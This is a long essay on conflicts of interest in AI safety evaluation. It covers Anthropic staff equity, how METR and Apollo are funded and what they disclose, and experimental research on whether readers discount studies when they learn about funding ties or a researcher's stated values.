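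He decided to accept the equity and the conflict for now, assuming he stayed long enough for the shares to become his. He planned to keep discussing the question with colleagues, friends and advisers, and he might divest if his role or the state of AI changed. In the meantime, he would try to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value.

This is much more informative than naming his employer, because readers learn that he weighed the money, what he wanted it for and what might change his mind. They still can't tell whether any passage of Claude's constitution would be different if he had refused the money. Disclosure helps less here than it would with a safety test, because a constitution contains no estimate that readers could lower by a third to allow for bias.

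His plan to reconsider also relies on the judgment of the person with the conflict, and the shares become harder to give up as they gain value. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026. But staff can sell shares more easily once a company is listed, so anyone who wants to end the conflict has fewer practical excuses for keeping them.

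### Shares promised to charity

Another Anthropic employee replied that equity barely affected their decisions. They had pledged half of it to charity in a legally binding agreement and expected to donate most of the rest. They had never noticed themselves thinking about its value when arguing inside the company for something commercially costly. They added that if money drove their decisions, they would put more effort into reducing their taxes.

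A reader objected that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee accepted this and said outsiders were entitled not to believe them. That seems right, since Elliott and Resnik's point about unnoticed influence also applies to AI staff. Another participant thought ambiguity made the problem worse. Humanity can barely measure AI risk, so an employee will rarely face an obvious choice between money and survival, and even honourable people tend to rationalise when the facts are unclear.

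A pledge to charity may remove less of the conflict than it seems to. Employees in the discussion said that Anthropic matched donations by relatively early staff three to one, on up to half of their equity. Suppose the employee with $3 million in shares pledges half, and the company matches the gift in shares. She keeps $1.5 million, and charities will get $6 million. A 10% fall in the share price now costs her $150,000 and the charities $600,000. The pledge has halved her personal financial incentive to call the model safe. But if she cares about the charities' money as much as her own, she has a larger stake in the share price than before.

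The employee who had pledged half saw this but reasoned that colleagues had promised far larger sums to similar causes, so anyone who cared about those causes would have about 99% as much altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed even without shares of their own. If so, giving up one's own equity does little about the altruistic part of the conflict. But the same reasoning is also an argument against relying on any employee who cares about those causes to judge whether the company should stop.

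### Paying safety staff in cash

In 2024, Carlsmith's critic had already proposed cash pay for the people who evaluate risk as a remedy. Carlsmith split this into several options. A company could stop giving equity to anyone, or it could pay only its safety staff in cash while keeping their total pay level with their colleagues'. Without either policy, safety staff could accept much lower pay, or colleagues and friends could press them to turn down equity. He worried that lower pay would put off strong researchers who are interested in safety but also care about money, a problem that only the first two policies avoid.

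One objection to replacing employees' equity with cash was the expense. A participant in the 2024 discussion estimated that mid-level engineers and researchers at large AI companies earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. Replacing that equity for a thousand people would cost around $600 million a year. But few employees evaluate risk, and replacing it for fifty of them would cost about $30 million, which a large AI company can afford. Deciding whom to include is harder, because executives and researchers outside the safety team also influence what the company releases.

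A better objection was that an evaluator with equity sends a stronger signal when she warns that a model is unsafe, since she is arguing against her own interest. Colleagues may also listen more readily to someone who would lose money with them. The table supports the first point, since a model is unsafe 97% of the time when an evaluator with shares says it is, against 90% for an evaluator without them. But companies release models after evaluators call them safe, and that judgment is much less reliable when it comes from an evaluator with shares. She also stays silent about 30% of the unsafe models, and any extra influence she has with colleagues doesn't help in those cases. The participant who raised the objection still favoured cash.

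Some suggested more unusual schemes, such as equity that pays out only if AI turns out to be safe and hugely beneficial. Another suggestion was to pay evaluators nothing until events proved them right, then give them an enormous prize. That scheme would exclude anyone who needs a salary.

Anthropic already applies the stricter rule to outsiders. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic could say that its employees don't claim to be independent, and that this is why it invites outsiders in. That answer is reasonable as long as the outsiders can overrule the employees, or at least contradict them in public.

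### Friends, convictions and recusal

The Anthropic employee also thought the argument focused on the wrong source of bias. They said people's social and professional surroundings distorted their views far more than equity did, and that just living in Berkeley or San Francisco probably had ten times the effect. Carlsmith's critic agreed that people should try to avoid those biases too.

Bero and Grundy would resist calling researchers' convictions conflicts of interest. They argue that a scientist can sell her shares but can't shed her convictions, and this is most persuasive as a warning about removal. Institutions handle serious financial conflicts by making people sell or keeping them out of the decision. If strong beliefs about AI risk counted as conflicts, the same rule would exclude nearly everyone who has thought hard about the subject, and the remaining evaluators would mostly be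 people who had never found it important.

Friendships, shared offices and hopes of a future job are not financial interests in the way shares are, but an institution can often do something about them. It can assign someone else to evaluate a friend's project or rent an office in another building. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she audits would generally count as conflicted. A company or evaluator can usefully ask whether it can end a tie without losing the expertise it needs. It can do so easily for shares and can also do so for many social ties, but not for a worldview.

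### What METR removes and what it discloses

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. Its funding comes from donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. However, the companies do give it access to models and a significant number of free tokens, the units in which developers charge for using a model.

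METR's policy is to mitigate conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in its reports on companies. Staff who work on a risk assessment write down the full details of any potential conflict and how they contributed to the assessment. They then ask whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would have materially less trust in the assessment if METR published all of this information. Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes this test in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* and uses it to criticize METR.

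The test at least requires METR's staff to imagine how an outsider would react, but the staff still decide what that reaction would be. Asking real outsiders might not be stricter. In a survey cited by Loewenstein and colleagues, more than 90% of patients had little or no worry about researchers' financial ties to drug companies. If METR relied on the judgment of people like these patients, it would allow serious conflicts.

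Some of METR's disclosures are candid. In a passage quoted by Gyges, it acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it worked from a research centre that also hosted some of those employees. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* went further and described how its need for good relations with companies had affected the work. METR had offered participating companies a way to withdraw silently, set a relatively high bar for challenging their redactions, and in some cases refrained from making an unflattering claim.

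This disclosure is more useful than a list of ties because readers learn the direction of the pressure. They can infer that the public report is probably somewhat more favorable to the companies than the evaluators' private opinions, though they can't tell by how much.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out nearly the opposite policy on payment. Apollo, which also evaluates AI models, generally asks its clients to pay a fair market price. It refuses payment that depends on the result, takes no other grants or investments from the organisations it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in an organisation away from that evaluation. These rules stop a developer from buying a particular verdict, but they can't stop it from choosing a more lenient evaluator next time. Loewenstein and colleagues describe the same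 weakness in credit-rating agencies before the mortgage crisis, when the firms whose bonds they rated could hire and fire them.

Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that when Anthropic announced this arrangement, it acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better.

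METR avoids depending on fees but still depends on access. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Gyges had objected in September that METR had too few staff for the job and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. The lack of a veto addresses only part of this objection, because an evaluator who might lose access after publishing one harsh report has a reason to save it for something important.

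### Donors who own AI stock

In 2026 critics made a less direct charge, that evaluators rely on donors whose wealth depends on the companies being evaluated. Bass (2026) said in a September post on X that the foundation Good Ventures held more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock, up from $500 million about 16 months earlier, and was the main funder of the network around METR. He concluded that METR could not afford to hurt Anthropic and was in effect "on Anthropic's payroll".

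Bak-Coleman made a more careful version of the argument in November. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, had called for AI companies to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. He replied that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities that set up evaluators, and that staff move freely between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asked readers to imagine oil companies in place of AI developers, with a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" paying for the inspectors.

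METR says it takes no money from Anthropic, which contradicts the claim about the payroll. Its published list of donors does less to settle the indirect charge. Good Ventures isn't on the list, but the list ends with "many others". It also includes pooled funds, such as those of Longview Philanthropy, whose contributors aren't identified. METR doesn't give amounts either. A reader would need to know what share of METR's budget comes from each donor and how much AI stock each donor holds.

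METR's rule on donations, as published on its website, also has a gap. It bars a junior engineer at Anthropic from giving $100 but doesn't mention outside investors, who may own billions of dollars' worth of shares.

The indirect pressure on an evaluator depends less on Anthropic's share price than on whether donors would punish the evaluator for bad news. Suppose that the foundation gives away 5% of Bass's figure of $7.7 billion each year, and that 1% of those gifts, or $3.85 million, goes to one evaluator. If the evaluator published a report that cut Anthropic's share price by 10%, the foundation would lose $770 million, but the evaluator would lose only $385,000 a year if its grant shrank in proportion. If the foundation were angry enough to stop funding it, the evaluator would lose the full $3.85 million a year.

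People who pay for AI evaluations usually do so because they worry about AI, and some would be disappointed if an evaluator never found anything wrong. Bass thinks the network profits from alarm, because fear creates demand for regulation and makes the models seem impressive. If donors' money can explain both a harsh report and a lenient one, readers don't know which way to correct for it.

Bak-Coleman anticipates the objection that some billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares. He answers that the structure matters more than individual intentions, and that independence depends on what a reasonable outsider would perceive. The first point is fair, since a foundation also benefits when its shares rise, because it has more to give away. The second confuses looking independent with being independent. An evaluator whose donors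 have no conflicts of interest could still be biased, and Bak-Coleman's diagram of connections doesn't identify a report that any of them distorted.

His point about staff is easy to confirm. Ajeya Cotra's work on AI timelines came out of the research programme at Open Philanthropy that Carlsmith later led. Carlsmith now works on Claude's constitution at Anthropic, and Cotra is on METR's technical staff. A rule about donations would not cover a tie like this, though the tie does not show that either of them has judged anything wrongly.

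Such connections don't guarantee friendliness, however. Bak-Coleman's examples include Guidelight, whose chief executive previously worked for OpenAI and Longview Philanthropy. Another founder, Steven Adler, who also used to work for OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company "most likely" to "get everyone killed".

METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is only modest evidence of METR's independence, because it agreed with Anthropic on the more important question.

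Under the terms of that review, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could tell readers whether it had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, similarly listed what METR had redacted from its earlier report on OpenAI's GPT-5, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of the cuts had affected the report's conclusions or tone.

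Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field can't develop safety standards while it relies on opaque judgment. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify. If companies published more of the evidence, people with different friends and funders could check the verdict, and METR's donors would matter less. Anthropic answers that some of the evidence would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets, so it shows that material to evaluators instead. For that evidence, readers have to trust the evaluator's judgment, including about which of its own conflicts are serious enough to mention.

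## Do readers judge research differently when they know who paid for it?

Evaluators such as METR disclose their ties so that readers can take them into account. In experiments, readers often trust a study less once they learn that a company paid for it. The effect is clearest when an experimenter points out the tie and asks them to rate the study, and it can disappear during their ordinary work. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where drug companies pay for many of the trials.

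### Doctors reading drug research

In *Does declaration of competing interests affect readers' perceptions?*, Chaudhry, Schroter and colleagues (2002) sent a short report on shingles pain to 300 readers of the BMJ, a British medical journal. One group read that the authors worked for a company, which was fictitious, and might hold stock options in it. The other group read that the same authors worked at an outpatient centre and had no competing interests. On five-point scales, the first group rated the report as less valid, believable, interesting, important and relevant. Some of this difference may come from a general dislike of company research, since an author's stock options don't make a topic less interesting.

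Only 59% of the readers replied, and they knew they were in a study. Chaudhry and colleagues also changed the authors' employer and declaration of interests together, so the trial can't show what a declaration adds when readers already know the employer. This matters for AI because a developer's name usually appears at the top of its papers.

Richard Smith, who co-wrote the report of the trial, edited the BMJ and was responsible for its policy on competing interests. The report declares that his salary was fixed and did not depend on whether the policy worked, though he might still have wanted it to work.

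Schroter and others ran a second trial in 2004 with two papers and three kinds of statement. Readers again found research less credible when the researchers had financial interests. Neither trial varied the quality of the research, so they couldn't show whether readers care more about who paid for a study or how well the researchers did it.

In 2012, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues tested whether knowing who funded a trial changes how doctors judge it. They wrote 27 summaries of imaginary trials of three invented drugs, according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health law centre at Harvard. Each drug had trials of low, medium and high rigour, and each trial came in three versions, one listing a drug company as the funder, one listing the US National Institutes of Health, and one not mentioning funding. The team collected ratings from 269 internists.

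The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones, but they also responded to who had paid. MDedge's *just say no industry sponsored studies*, a news report for physicians, says they were 36% less willing to prescribe a drug after a low-rigour trial than after a medium-rigour one, and 32% less willing after a company-funded trial than after one with no funding statement. These percentages appear to be falls in odds, so if half of the doctors would otherwise have prescribed the drug, about 40% would do so after learning that a company had paid. Company funding therefore reduced willingness to prescribe nearly as much as a drop from medium to low rigour did. The doctors also rated the company-funded trials as less rigorous, though the methods were the same.

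The doctors had a strong hint about what to look for. According to NEJM (2012), which published the study, they knew that the trials were imaginary and that the researchers wanted to see how funding disclosures affected them.

Later trials have found smaller effects or none. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* compared three versions of trial abstracts and found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on French general practitioners' confidence in the conclusions. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists read abstracts about a fictitious antipsychotic. Although they were critical of the drug industry, they found the results just as reliable and relevant when told that industry had funded the research. They were more critical when the abstract reported that the drug worked, the result a sponsor would want.

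Psychiatrists who met with drug company representatives or received company funding found the trial more credible than their colleagues did. This is only a correlation, and doctors who already trust drug companies may be more willing to meet their representatives. Still, readers have interests too, and many people who read AI companies' safety reports work for such a company or would like to.

### Peer reviewers at work

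The best evidence from ordinary working conditions comes from a trial by John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019), *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*. (This is Leslie John, not the philosopher Stephen John.) The trial used 1,480 manuscripts that the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* sent out for review between 2014 and 2018. Some reviewers received the authors' full conflict-of-interest disclosures by email, and others reviewed the same manuscripts without them. The reviewers didn't know who the authors were, so they couldn't guess at conflicts from the names.

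The disclosures had no detectable effect on reviewers' ratings. On a scale from 1 to 5, reviewers who saw them gave an average of 2.74, and those who didn't gave 2.70. For papers with a declared conflict, the averages were 2.96 and 2.85, so reviewers who knew about the conflict were slightly kinder, if anything. The 95% interval for this second difference runs from a fall of 0.05 points to a rise of 0.26. Chaudhry and colleagues had designed their trial to detect a difference of half a point, and the ratings are hard to reconcile with a penalty even a tenth as large.

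Afterwards, reviewers told John and colleagues that conflicts of interest were important and that they could correct for them if authors disclosed them, though they had not done so in the trial. The team also asked reviewers who had seen the disclosure what scores they would have given without it, and asked the others what scores they would have given with it. Their answers averaged 2.67, and their actual scores averaged 2.69.

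John and colleagues think the earlier experiments exaggerated the effect of disclosure, because doctors who read several abstracts in a row notice that the funding changes and know that the respectable answer is to distrust industry. Noticing the change can't be the whole explanation, because Chaudhry's readers each saw only one paper and still marked it down. UCSF's *Conflict of Interest Statements Don’t Affect Peer Review* (2019), a press release from one researcher's university, suggests that reviewers ignored the disclosures because they had no clear guidelines on how a conflict should change a rating.

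Another possible reason is that the journal's form covers grants, travel, equipment and help with writing, so authors disclose many ties that would worry nobody. However, John and colleagues found that it made no difference whether the money came from companies or from governments, universities and non-profits. Reviewers also had the whole manuscript and the training to judge it, so they may have thought they could spot any bias themselves, though Bero and Grundy's evidence suggests that careful readers miss some of it.

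The trial covered one journal in one specialty and measured whether reviewers thought a paper deserved to be published. A reviewer could recommend publishing a company's study and still hesitate to prescribe the company's drug.

### Company scientists and the public

Most people never see a disclosure form, but they may hear where a scientist works. In *Public perception of scientists* (2023), Sonmez, Makarovs and Allum showed 1,005 American adults pairs of imaginary scientists and asked which one should advise their local government. The scientists' sex, race, field and employer varied at random, and half of the participants also learned which political party each scientist supported.

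Among participants who weren't shown the scientists' party, working for a university instead of the government raised a scientist's chance of selection by 9 percentage points. Field mattered more. Physicists, medical scientists and environmental scientists were 16 to 31 points more likely to be selected than economists. Participants thought company scientists were less likely than government scientists to care about the public's interests when doing research. They doubted company scientists' motives more than their ability, as one would hope if people are thinking about conflicts of interest.

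However, Democrats preferred university scientists, while Republicans preferred industry scientists. A scientist's employer can therefore make some people trust her more and others trust her less. Participants paid less attention to the employer once they knew the scientists' political party.

Sonmez and colleagues collected their answers in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. They asked about scientists in general, without mentioning any particular finding, so respondents might have judged a company scientist differently if she had reported that her employer's product was dangerous.

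### How large should the discount be?

Experiments with invented drugs can show that readers discount company-funded results, but they can't show whether the discount is justified, because an invented drug has no real effect to compare with readers' judgments. To tell whether it is justified, readers need to know how much company funding changes results.

The standard source is a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that combines evidence from medical studies. Andreas Lundh, Lisa Bero and colleagues compared drug and device studies with and without industry sponsors. Sponsored studies were about 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked, and about 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

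Readers can't work out how much to discount company trials from the 1.27 figure alone, because the right correction depends on why companies get better results. Suppose half of all new drugs work, and independent trials give a favourable result for 80% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't. Half of these trials will be favourable, and a reader who sees a favourable one should be 80% sure that the drug works. If company trials are 1.27 times as likely to be favourable, 63.5% of them will be, and this could happen for two quite different reasons.

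| Why company trials are favourable more often | Chance that the drug works after a favourable company trial |
|---|---|
| Companies test the same mix of drugs, but turn 27% of unfavourable results into favourable ones | 67% |
| Companies report honestly, but test better drugs, 72.5% of which work | 91% |

A reader who starts with 80% confidence and learns that a company paid for the research should drop to 67% in the first story and rise to 91% in the second. The truth is probably a mixture, since companies slant some results but also avoid spending money on drugs they expect to fail. If Kesselheim's doctors changed their beliefs about a drug as much as their willingness to prescribe it, their 32% fall in odds would take them from 80% to about 73%. That drop is too small for the first story and in the wrong direction for the second.

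The size of the funding effect also varies between fields. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) cites an analysis of nutrition research in which studies paid for entirely by industry were about seven times as likely as studies with no industry money to reach a favourable conclusion rather than an unfavourable one. A reader who knew how much to discount industry-funded drug trials would trust industry-funded nutrition studies far too much if they applied the same discount.

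Readers often don't know the direction of the bias either. From "The author has consulted for Company X", they can't tell whether X makes the product under test or a rival product. Even an author who wants to help X may overstate or understate how certain the findings are. Bosten and Kleinberg point out that a company can gain from both, since findings that sound too certain make it look credible and findings that sound too uncertain can protect it from unwelcome conclusions.

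Even a reader who knew the direction and size of a bias would probably correct for it too little. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) describes research on anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one hears. In this research, people remain influenced by advice even after a clear warning that it was random. An expert's biased estimate should be harder to ignore than a random number, because it contains some real information.

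Disclosure looks more helpful in some laboratory experiments, but Cain and Banker think the conditions are unrealistic. In one experiment, people guessed values with help from advisers who earned more when the guesses were too high. After each round, the guessers often learned that an adviser had given a number outside the range she knew to be possible, which meant she had lied. That feedback made it easy to use the disclosure well. Readers of research rarely get such feedback, and the author usually believes what she wrote.

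### Strong studies and weak ones

The doctors in Kesselheim's study gave lower ratings to company-funded trials of every quality, including large and well-designed ones. This worried his team, who thought a trial's rigour should matter more than its funding.

The worry makes sense if rigour limits how much a sponsor can bias the results. Suppose again that half of all drugs work. A rigorous trial gives a favourable result for 90% of working drugs and 5% of useless ones, while a weak trial gives one for 70% of working drugs and 20% of useless ones. Without bias, a favourable result should leave a reader 95% sure that the drug works after the rigorous trial and 78% sure after the weak one. Suppose the sponsor can turn 5% of unfavourable results into favourable ones in the rigorous trial, and 40% in the weak one. The reader's confidence should then fall to 90% for the rigorous trial and 61%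 for the weak one.

A reader who knows only that both trials had a sponsor might lower her confidence in each by 10 percentage points. Her confidence would then be 85% for the rigorous trial, which is too low, and 68% for the weak one, which is too high. Lowering both equally ignores information in the methods section about how much the sponsor could have influenced the results. Blinding, a large sample and outcomes chosen in advance all limit that influence.

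Rigour doesn't remove every source of bias. A sponsor can run a rigorous trial against an unusually poor competitor, or publish only the rigorous trials that had favourable results. *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility* (2011) argues that lower ratings may be justified because financial interests do influence published conclusions. It is therefore reasonable to discount a rigorous company study somewhat, but a mistake to discount all company studies equally.

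The same problem would arise with AI evaluations. A developer that publishes its prompts, exact counts and scoring rules has less freedom to make its model look good than one that publishes only a percentage, so readers have less reason to discount its results. But it may still have chosen a test that it expected the model to pass, and counting the answers carefully would not reveal that.

### Ties that look like credentials

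Disclosure can also make people trust an author more. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) describes earlier research suggesting that patients may take a doctor's disclosure as a sign of expertise or professional standing. A client may assume that a financial adviser who has invested in a fund knows a lot about it. People are also reluctant to suspect someone they know, so few patients can imagine company money influencing their own doctor, even though many accept that it might influence doctors in general.

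*The relationship between the physician and pharmaceutical industry*, a set of policy proposals, warns that a long list of sponsors can make a speaker look both prestigious and independent if nothing shows which ones matter. An AI researcher who declares advisory work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and two governments discloses four possible conflicts of interest, but also tells readers that important people want her opinion. Readers may be right to take this as evidence of expertise, but it isn't evidence that she is unbiased, and a single rating of "trust" would mix the two together.

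### Following advice that people distrust

Sah and colleagues found a stranger effect in six experiments. In the first, they recruited 240 people at a truck parked in Pittsburgh, made half of them advisers, and paired each adviser with one of the others, who had to choose between two lotteries. Nearly everyone in an earlier test had preferred the prizes in lottery A, but most advisers would win a prize only if their partner chose lottery B. Some of these advisers had to disclose this conflict of interest in writing. The partner could see all the prizes and chose while the adviser watched.

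Among people with a conflicted adviser, 42% chose the worse lottery when the conflict was not disclosed, compared with 76% when it was. Yet people whose adviser had recommended that lottery and disclosed the conflict were less likely to agree that the adviser had put their interests first. They were also less pleased with their choice and had felt more uncomfortable about refusing the recommendation.

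Sah and colleagues compare hearing an adviser disclose an interest to meeting a beggar. "I get a prize if you choose B" is meant as a warning, but it can sound like "please choose B", and people find it hard to refuse a request made in person. Those who chose B unhappily don't seem to have done so out of generosity, since many changed their minds once the adviser left. In one experiment, 71% of those who received a disclosure chose B in front of the adviser, but only 41% stuck with it in private.

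| Situation | Chose the worse lottery without disclosure | Chose it after the adviser disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Small prizes, adviser watching | 42% | 76% |
| Larger prizes, adviser watching | 30% | 75% |
| Adviser knows about a mystery prize | 55% | 82% |
| Decision made in private | 12% | 42% |

It also mattered who made the disclosure. In the fourth experiment, 77% chose the worse lottery when the adviser disclosed the conflict in person. The share fell to 60% when the experimenters disclosed it and the adviser knew, and to 43% when the adviser didn't know. People trusted the advice about equally in all three cases, so the difference came from social pressure.

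The prizes were mostly sweets, drinks and gift cards, and people might resist more if a bad choice cost them their savings. Raising the top prize from $20 to $50 didn't weaken the effect, but the stakes were still far lower than in a medical decision.

This pressure should hardly affect readers of AI safety research, who usually have never met a paper's author and gain her nothing by believing it. It could affect a government official who hears about a model's safety from the developer's staff, or an evaluator who shares an office with them. If a colleague tells the evaluator in person that a harsh verdict would lower the value of her shares, she discloses a conflict but also makes that verdict more awkward to deliver. The evidence from the lotteries suggests that it would be better for someone else to report the conflict and for the evaluator to decide after the colleague has left.

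### Findings about AI

No published experiment appears to have varied the funder or laboratory named on an AI safety finding and measured whether readers believed it. The medical evidence suggests that readers will react to a prominent disclosure and that many will ignore a routine one. It gives little idea of how strongly they would react or whether their reaction would be justified.

Three things make the correction harder than in medicine. A drug company nearly always wants its drug to work, while an AI developer may gain from a reassuring safety report or, if Bass is right that alarm makes models seem impressive, from a frightening one. Chaudhry used a fictitious company, but readers already have opinions about OpenAI or Anthropic and may use a disclosure to confirm them. Finally, ties to industry are so common that disclosing them does little to help readers find the biased papers. Bosten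 and Kleinberg examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots, and found that more than a third of those from 2024 had at least one author with a company affiliation.

An experiment could copy Kesselheim's design. Researchers would write up one evaluation of one model and attribute it, in different versions, to the model's developer, a rival developer, METR or a university. Half the versions would call the model safe and half dangerous. Some would give exact counts and the full list of prompts, and others only a percentage. If readers discounted a "safe" verdict from the developer more than a "dangerous" one, and discounted both less when they could see the counts, they would be using the disclosure sensibly. To avoid the weakness in Kesselheim's study, the researchers should show each reader a single report and not mention that the study is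 about funding.

This would still leave open how much readers should discount a result because of who paid for it. Lundh and colleagues could estimate the effect of sponsorship because medicine has thousands of trials with and without company money. AI has few independent evaluations to compare with developers' own, and outsiders often can't test a model before its release. Developers could supply a first estimate by letting outside teams choose which published tests to repeat on the same version of a model. If the developers had reported harm rates that were, say, a fifth lower on average than the outside teams found, readers could correct for that difference, at least in tests of that kind.

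## Do readers trust researchers who state their values?

Readers sometimes rate a study lower when they learn who paid for it. Values are harder to interpret than funding. "The developer pays me" suggests that the results may favour the developer, while "I care more about public health than economic growth" may put off one reader and reassure another. In experiments, people do react to such statements, but their reaction depends heavily on which value the researcher states and what she concludes. It is doubtful whether they also penalise researchers simply for stating a value, since one study found such a penalty but its replication did not.

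### The BPA experiments

Elliott and colleagues invented a scientist, Dr Riley Spence, who had spent decades studying chemicals in consumer products. Participants read about his public talk in Washington on bisphenol A (BPA), then saw his final slide. BPA is an additive used in plastic bottles and food can linings, and it may interfere with hormones. Experts really did disagree about its safety. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration declared it safe, while another government programme was worried about the amounts people were already taking in.

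In the first experiment, the slide gave Spence's view of the science and came in six versions. He concluded either that BPA causes harm or that it doesn't, and he favoured promoting economic growth, favoured protecting public health, or didn't mention his values. The second experiment worked the same way, except that he recommended stronger or weaker regulation. Participants had already said whether they would choose growth or public health if the two conflicted, so the team knew who shared his values.

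The stated values were broad policy preferences, much less concrete than the premises that Myrdal wanted. The first experiment had 494 American participants and the second had 482. They earned 75 cents each on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and were younger, better educated and more liberal than Americans in general.

The team measured trust by averaging seven ratings, each on a scale from 1 to 7. Participants rated how much they trusted Spence to reach conclusions independently of his funders and political values, to consider studies that didn't match those values, and to report all sides and the uncertainties fairly to Congress and the news media. A second scale covered qualities such as competence, honesty and sincerity.

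In the first experiment, Spence lost an average of 0.89 points of trust when he said he favoured growth and 0.46 points when he said he favoured public health. His conclusion had a larger effect than either statement, with people trusting him 1.33 points more when he found that BPA was harmful. The table shows how stating each value changed trust in Spence, compared with when he reached the same conclusion without stating his values. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

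| Readers' own priority | Spence's conclusion | He favours growth | He favours public health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | BPA is harmless | −1.01* | −0.47 |
| Growth | BPA is harmful | +0.10 | −0.42 |
| Public health | BPA is harmless | −1.64* | −0.19 |
| Public health | BPA is harmful | −0.67* | −0.92* |

No group in either experiment trusted Spence significantly more because he had stated his values, not even the people who shared them. This counts against the hope that readers will trust researchers more for stating their values.

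When Spence favoured growth, he seemed to lose less trust among people who shared his values. In all four comparisons across the two experiments, his loss was 0.6 to 1.2 points larger among people who put health first than among people who put growth first. But the groups were small, and only one of the four gaps is more than twice its standard error. When he favoured public health, there was no consistent pattern. When he valued health and found BPA harmful, he lost 0.92 points among people who agreed with him about health, but only 0.42 among people who didn't.

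In that case, readers may have cared less about whether Spence was on their side than about whether he had found what he would have wanted to find. A conclusion that runs against a scientist's values is less likely to come from wishful thinking, and Spence usually lost less trust when he reached one. Among people who put growth first, for instance, stating that he favoured growth lowered trust in him by a full point if he found BPA harmless, but did not lower it if he found BPA harmful.

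In the second experiment, Spence lost 1.05 points of trust by favouring growth, but an average of only 0.27 by favouring public health, which could be chance. Elliott and colleagues suggest that people accept values more readily in policy advice than in science. The best evidence for this comes from participants who put health first. Among them, Spence lost 0.92 points when he favoured health and found harm, but only 0.06 when he favoured health and recommended stronger regulation. The suggestion doesn't fit the results when Spence favoured growth, because he lost at least as much trust on average when he gave policy advice as when he reported science.

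Some of the drop in trust may come from how the questions were worded. Two of the seven trust ratings mention Spence's political values, and readers who had just learned his values could rate him lower on those two without thinking him less honest. But both ratings would have to fall by about 1.6 points, which is a lot, to produce the whole drop of 0.46. The scale for competence and honesty fell too, so the wording is at most part of the explanation. Neither scale measured whether people believed that BPA was harmful, so readers may have trusted Spence less and still accepted his finding.

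### The replication

Elliott and colleagues called their results exploratory and asked others to repeat the work. Daniel Hicks and Emilio Lobato did so in *Values Disclosures and Trust in Science* (2022). They found no clear evidence that Spence lost trust by disclosing his values or gained trust when readers shared them. But people again trusted him more when he reported that BPA was harmful.

Chance could easily explain why the shared-values effect disappeared. The original team divided nearly 500 people into four groups of 90 to 165, then tested two value statements on two scales in each group. With 16 tests on groups of that size, some results will look important by chance, and real effects will often look larger than they are.

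The drop of 0.89 when Spence favoured growth is unlikely to be due to chance, because it is about five times its standard error. Participants may have changed since the first study in September 2015. By 2022 the Covid-19 pandemic had made the choice between public health and the economy a familiar political argument, and a scientist who took a side may no longer have surprised anyone. The result also depends on how the penalty is defined. An average over both values combines a large drop with a smaller one, so a study could find no general penalty for disclosure even if readers still disliked one of the values.

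The larger a study is, the smaller the effects a null result can rule out. In the original experiment, the standard error for the average effect of each value statement on trust was 0.18. A replication with twice as many people would reduce it to about 0.13, giving a 95% interval of roughly 0.25 points either side of the estimate. An estimate of zero would then rule out losses of trust of 0.46 or 0.89 points, but not one of 0.2.

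The replication would be much weaker evidence about the effect of shared values, because that effect is a difference between groups. In the first experiment, the gaps between people who put growth first and people who put health first had standard errors of about 0.4 to 0.6. Even with twice as many participants, a measured gap of zero would be compatible with a true gap of more than half a point. The replication therefore gives more reason to doubt that disclosure greatly reduces trust among readers overall than to conclude that readers don't care whether a scientist shares their values.

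### Researchers with a personal stake

Readers divided quite sharply over a different kind of disclosure, in which researchers say whether their topic affects them personally. In *When research is me-search*, Altenmüller, Lange and Gollwitzer (2021) had German participants read a short research proposal by a fictional Dr Lohr. In the first study, Lohr planned to investigate how people react to queer colleagues, and wrote either "as someone who identifies as homosexual" or as someone who does not. In the second, Lohr planned to investigate how people see vegans, and either was or wasn't vegan.

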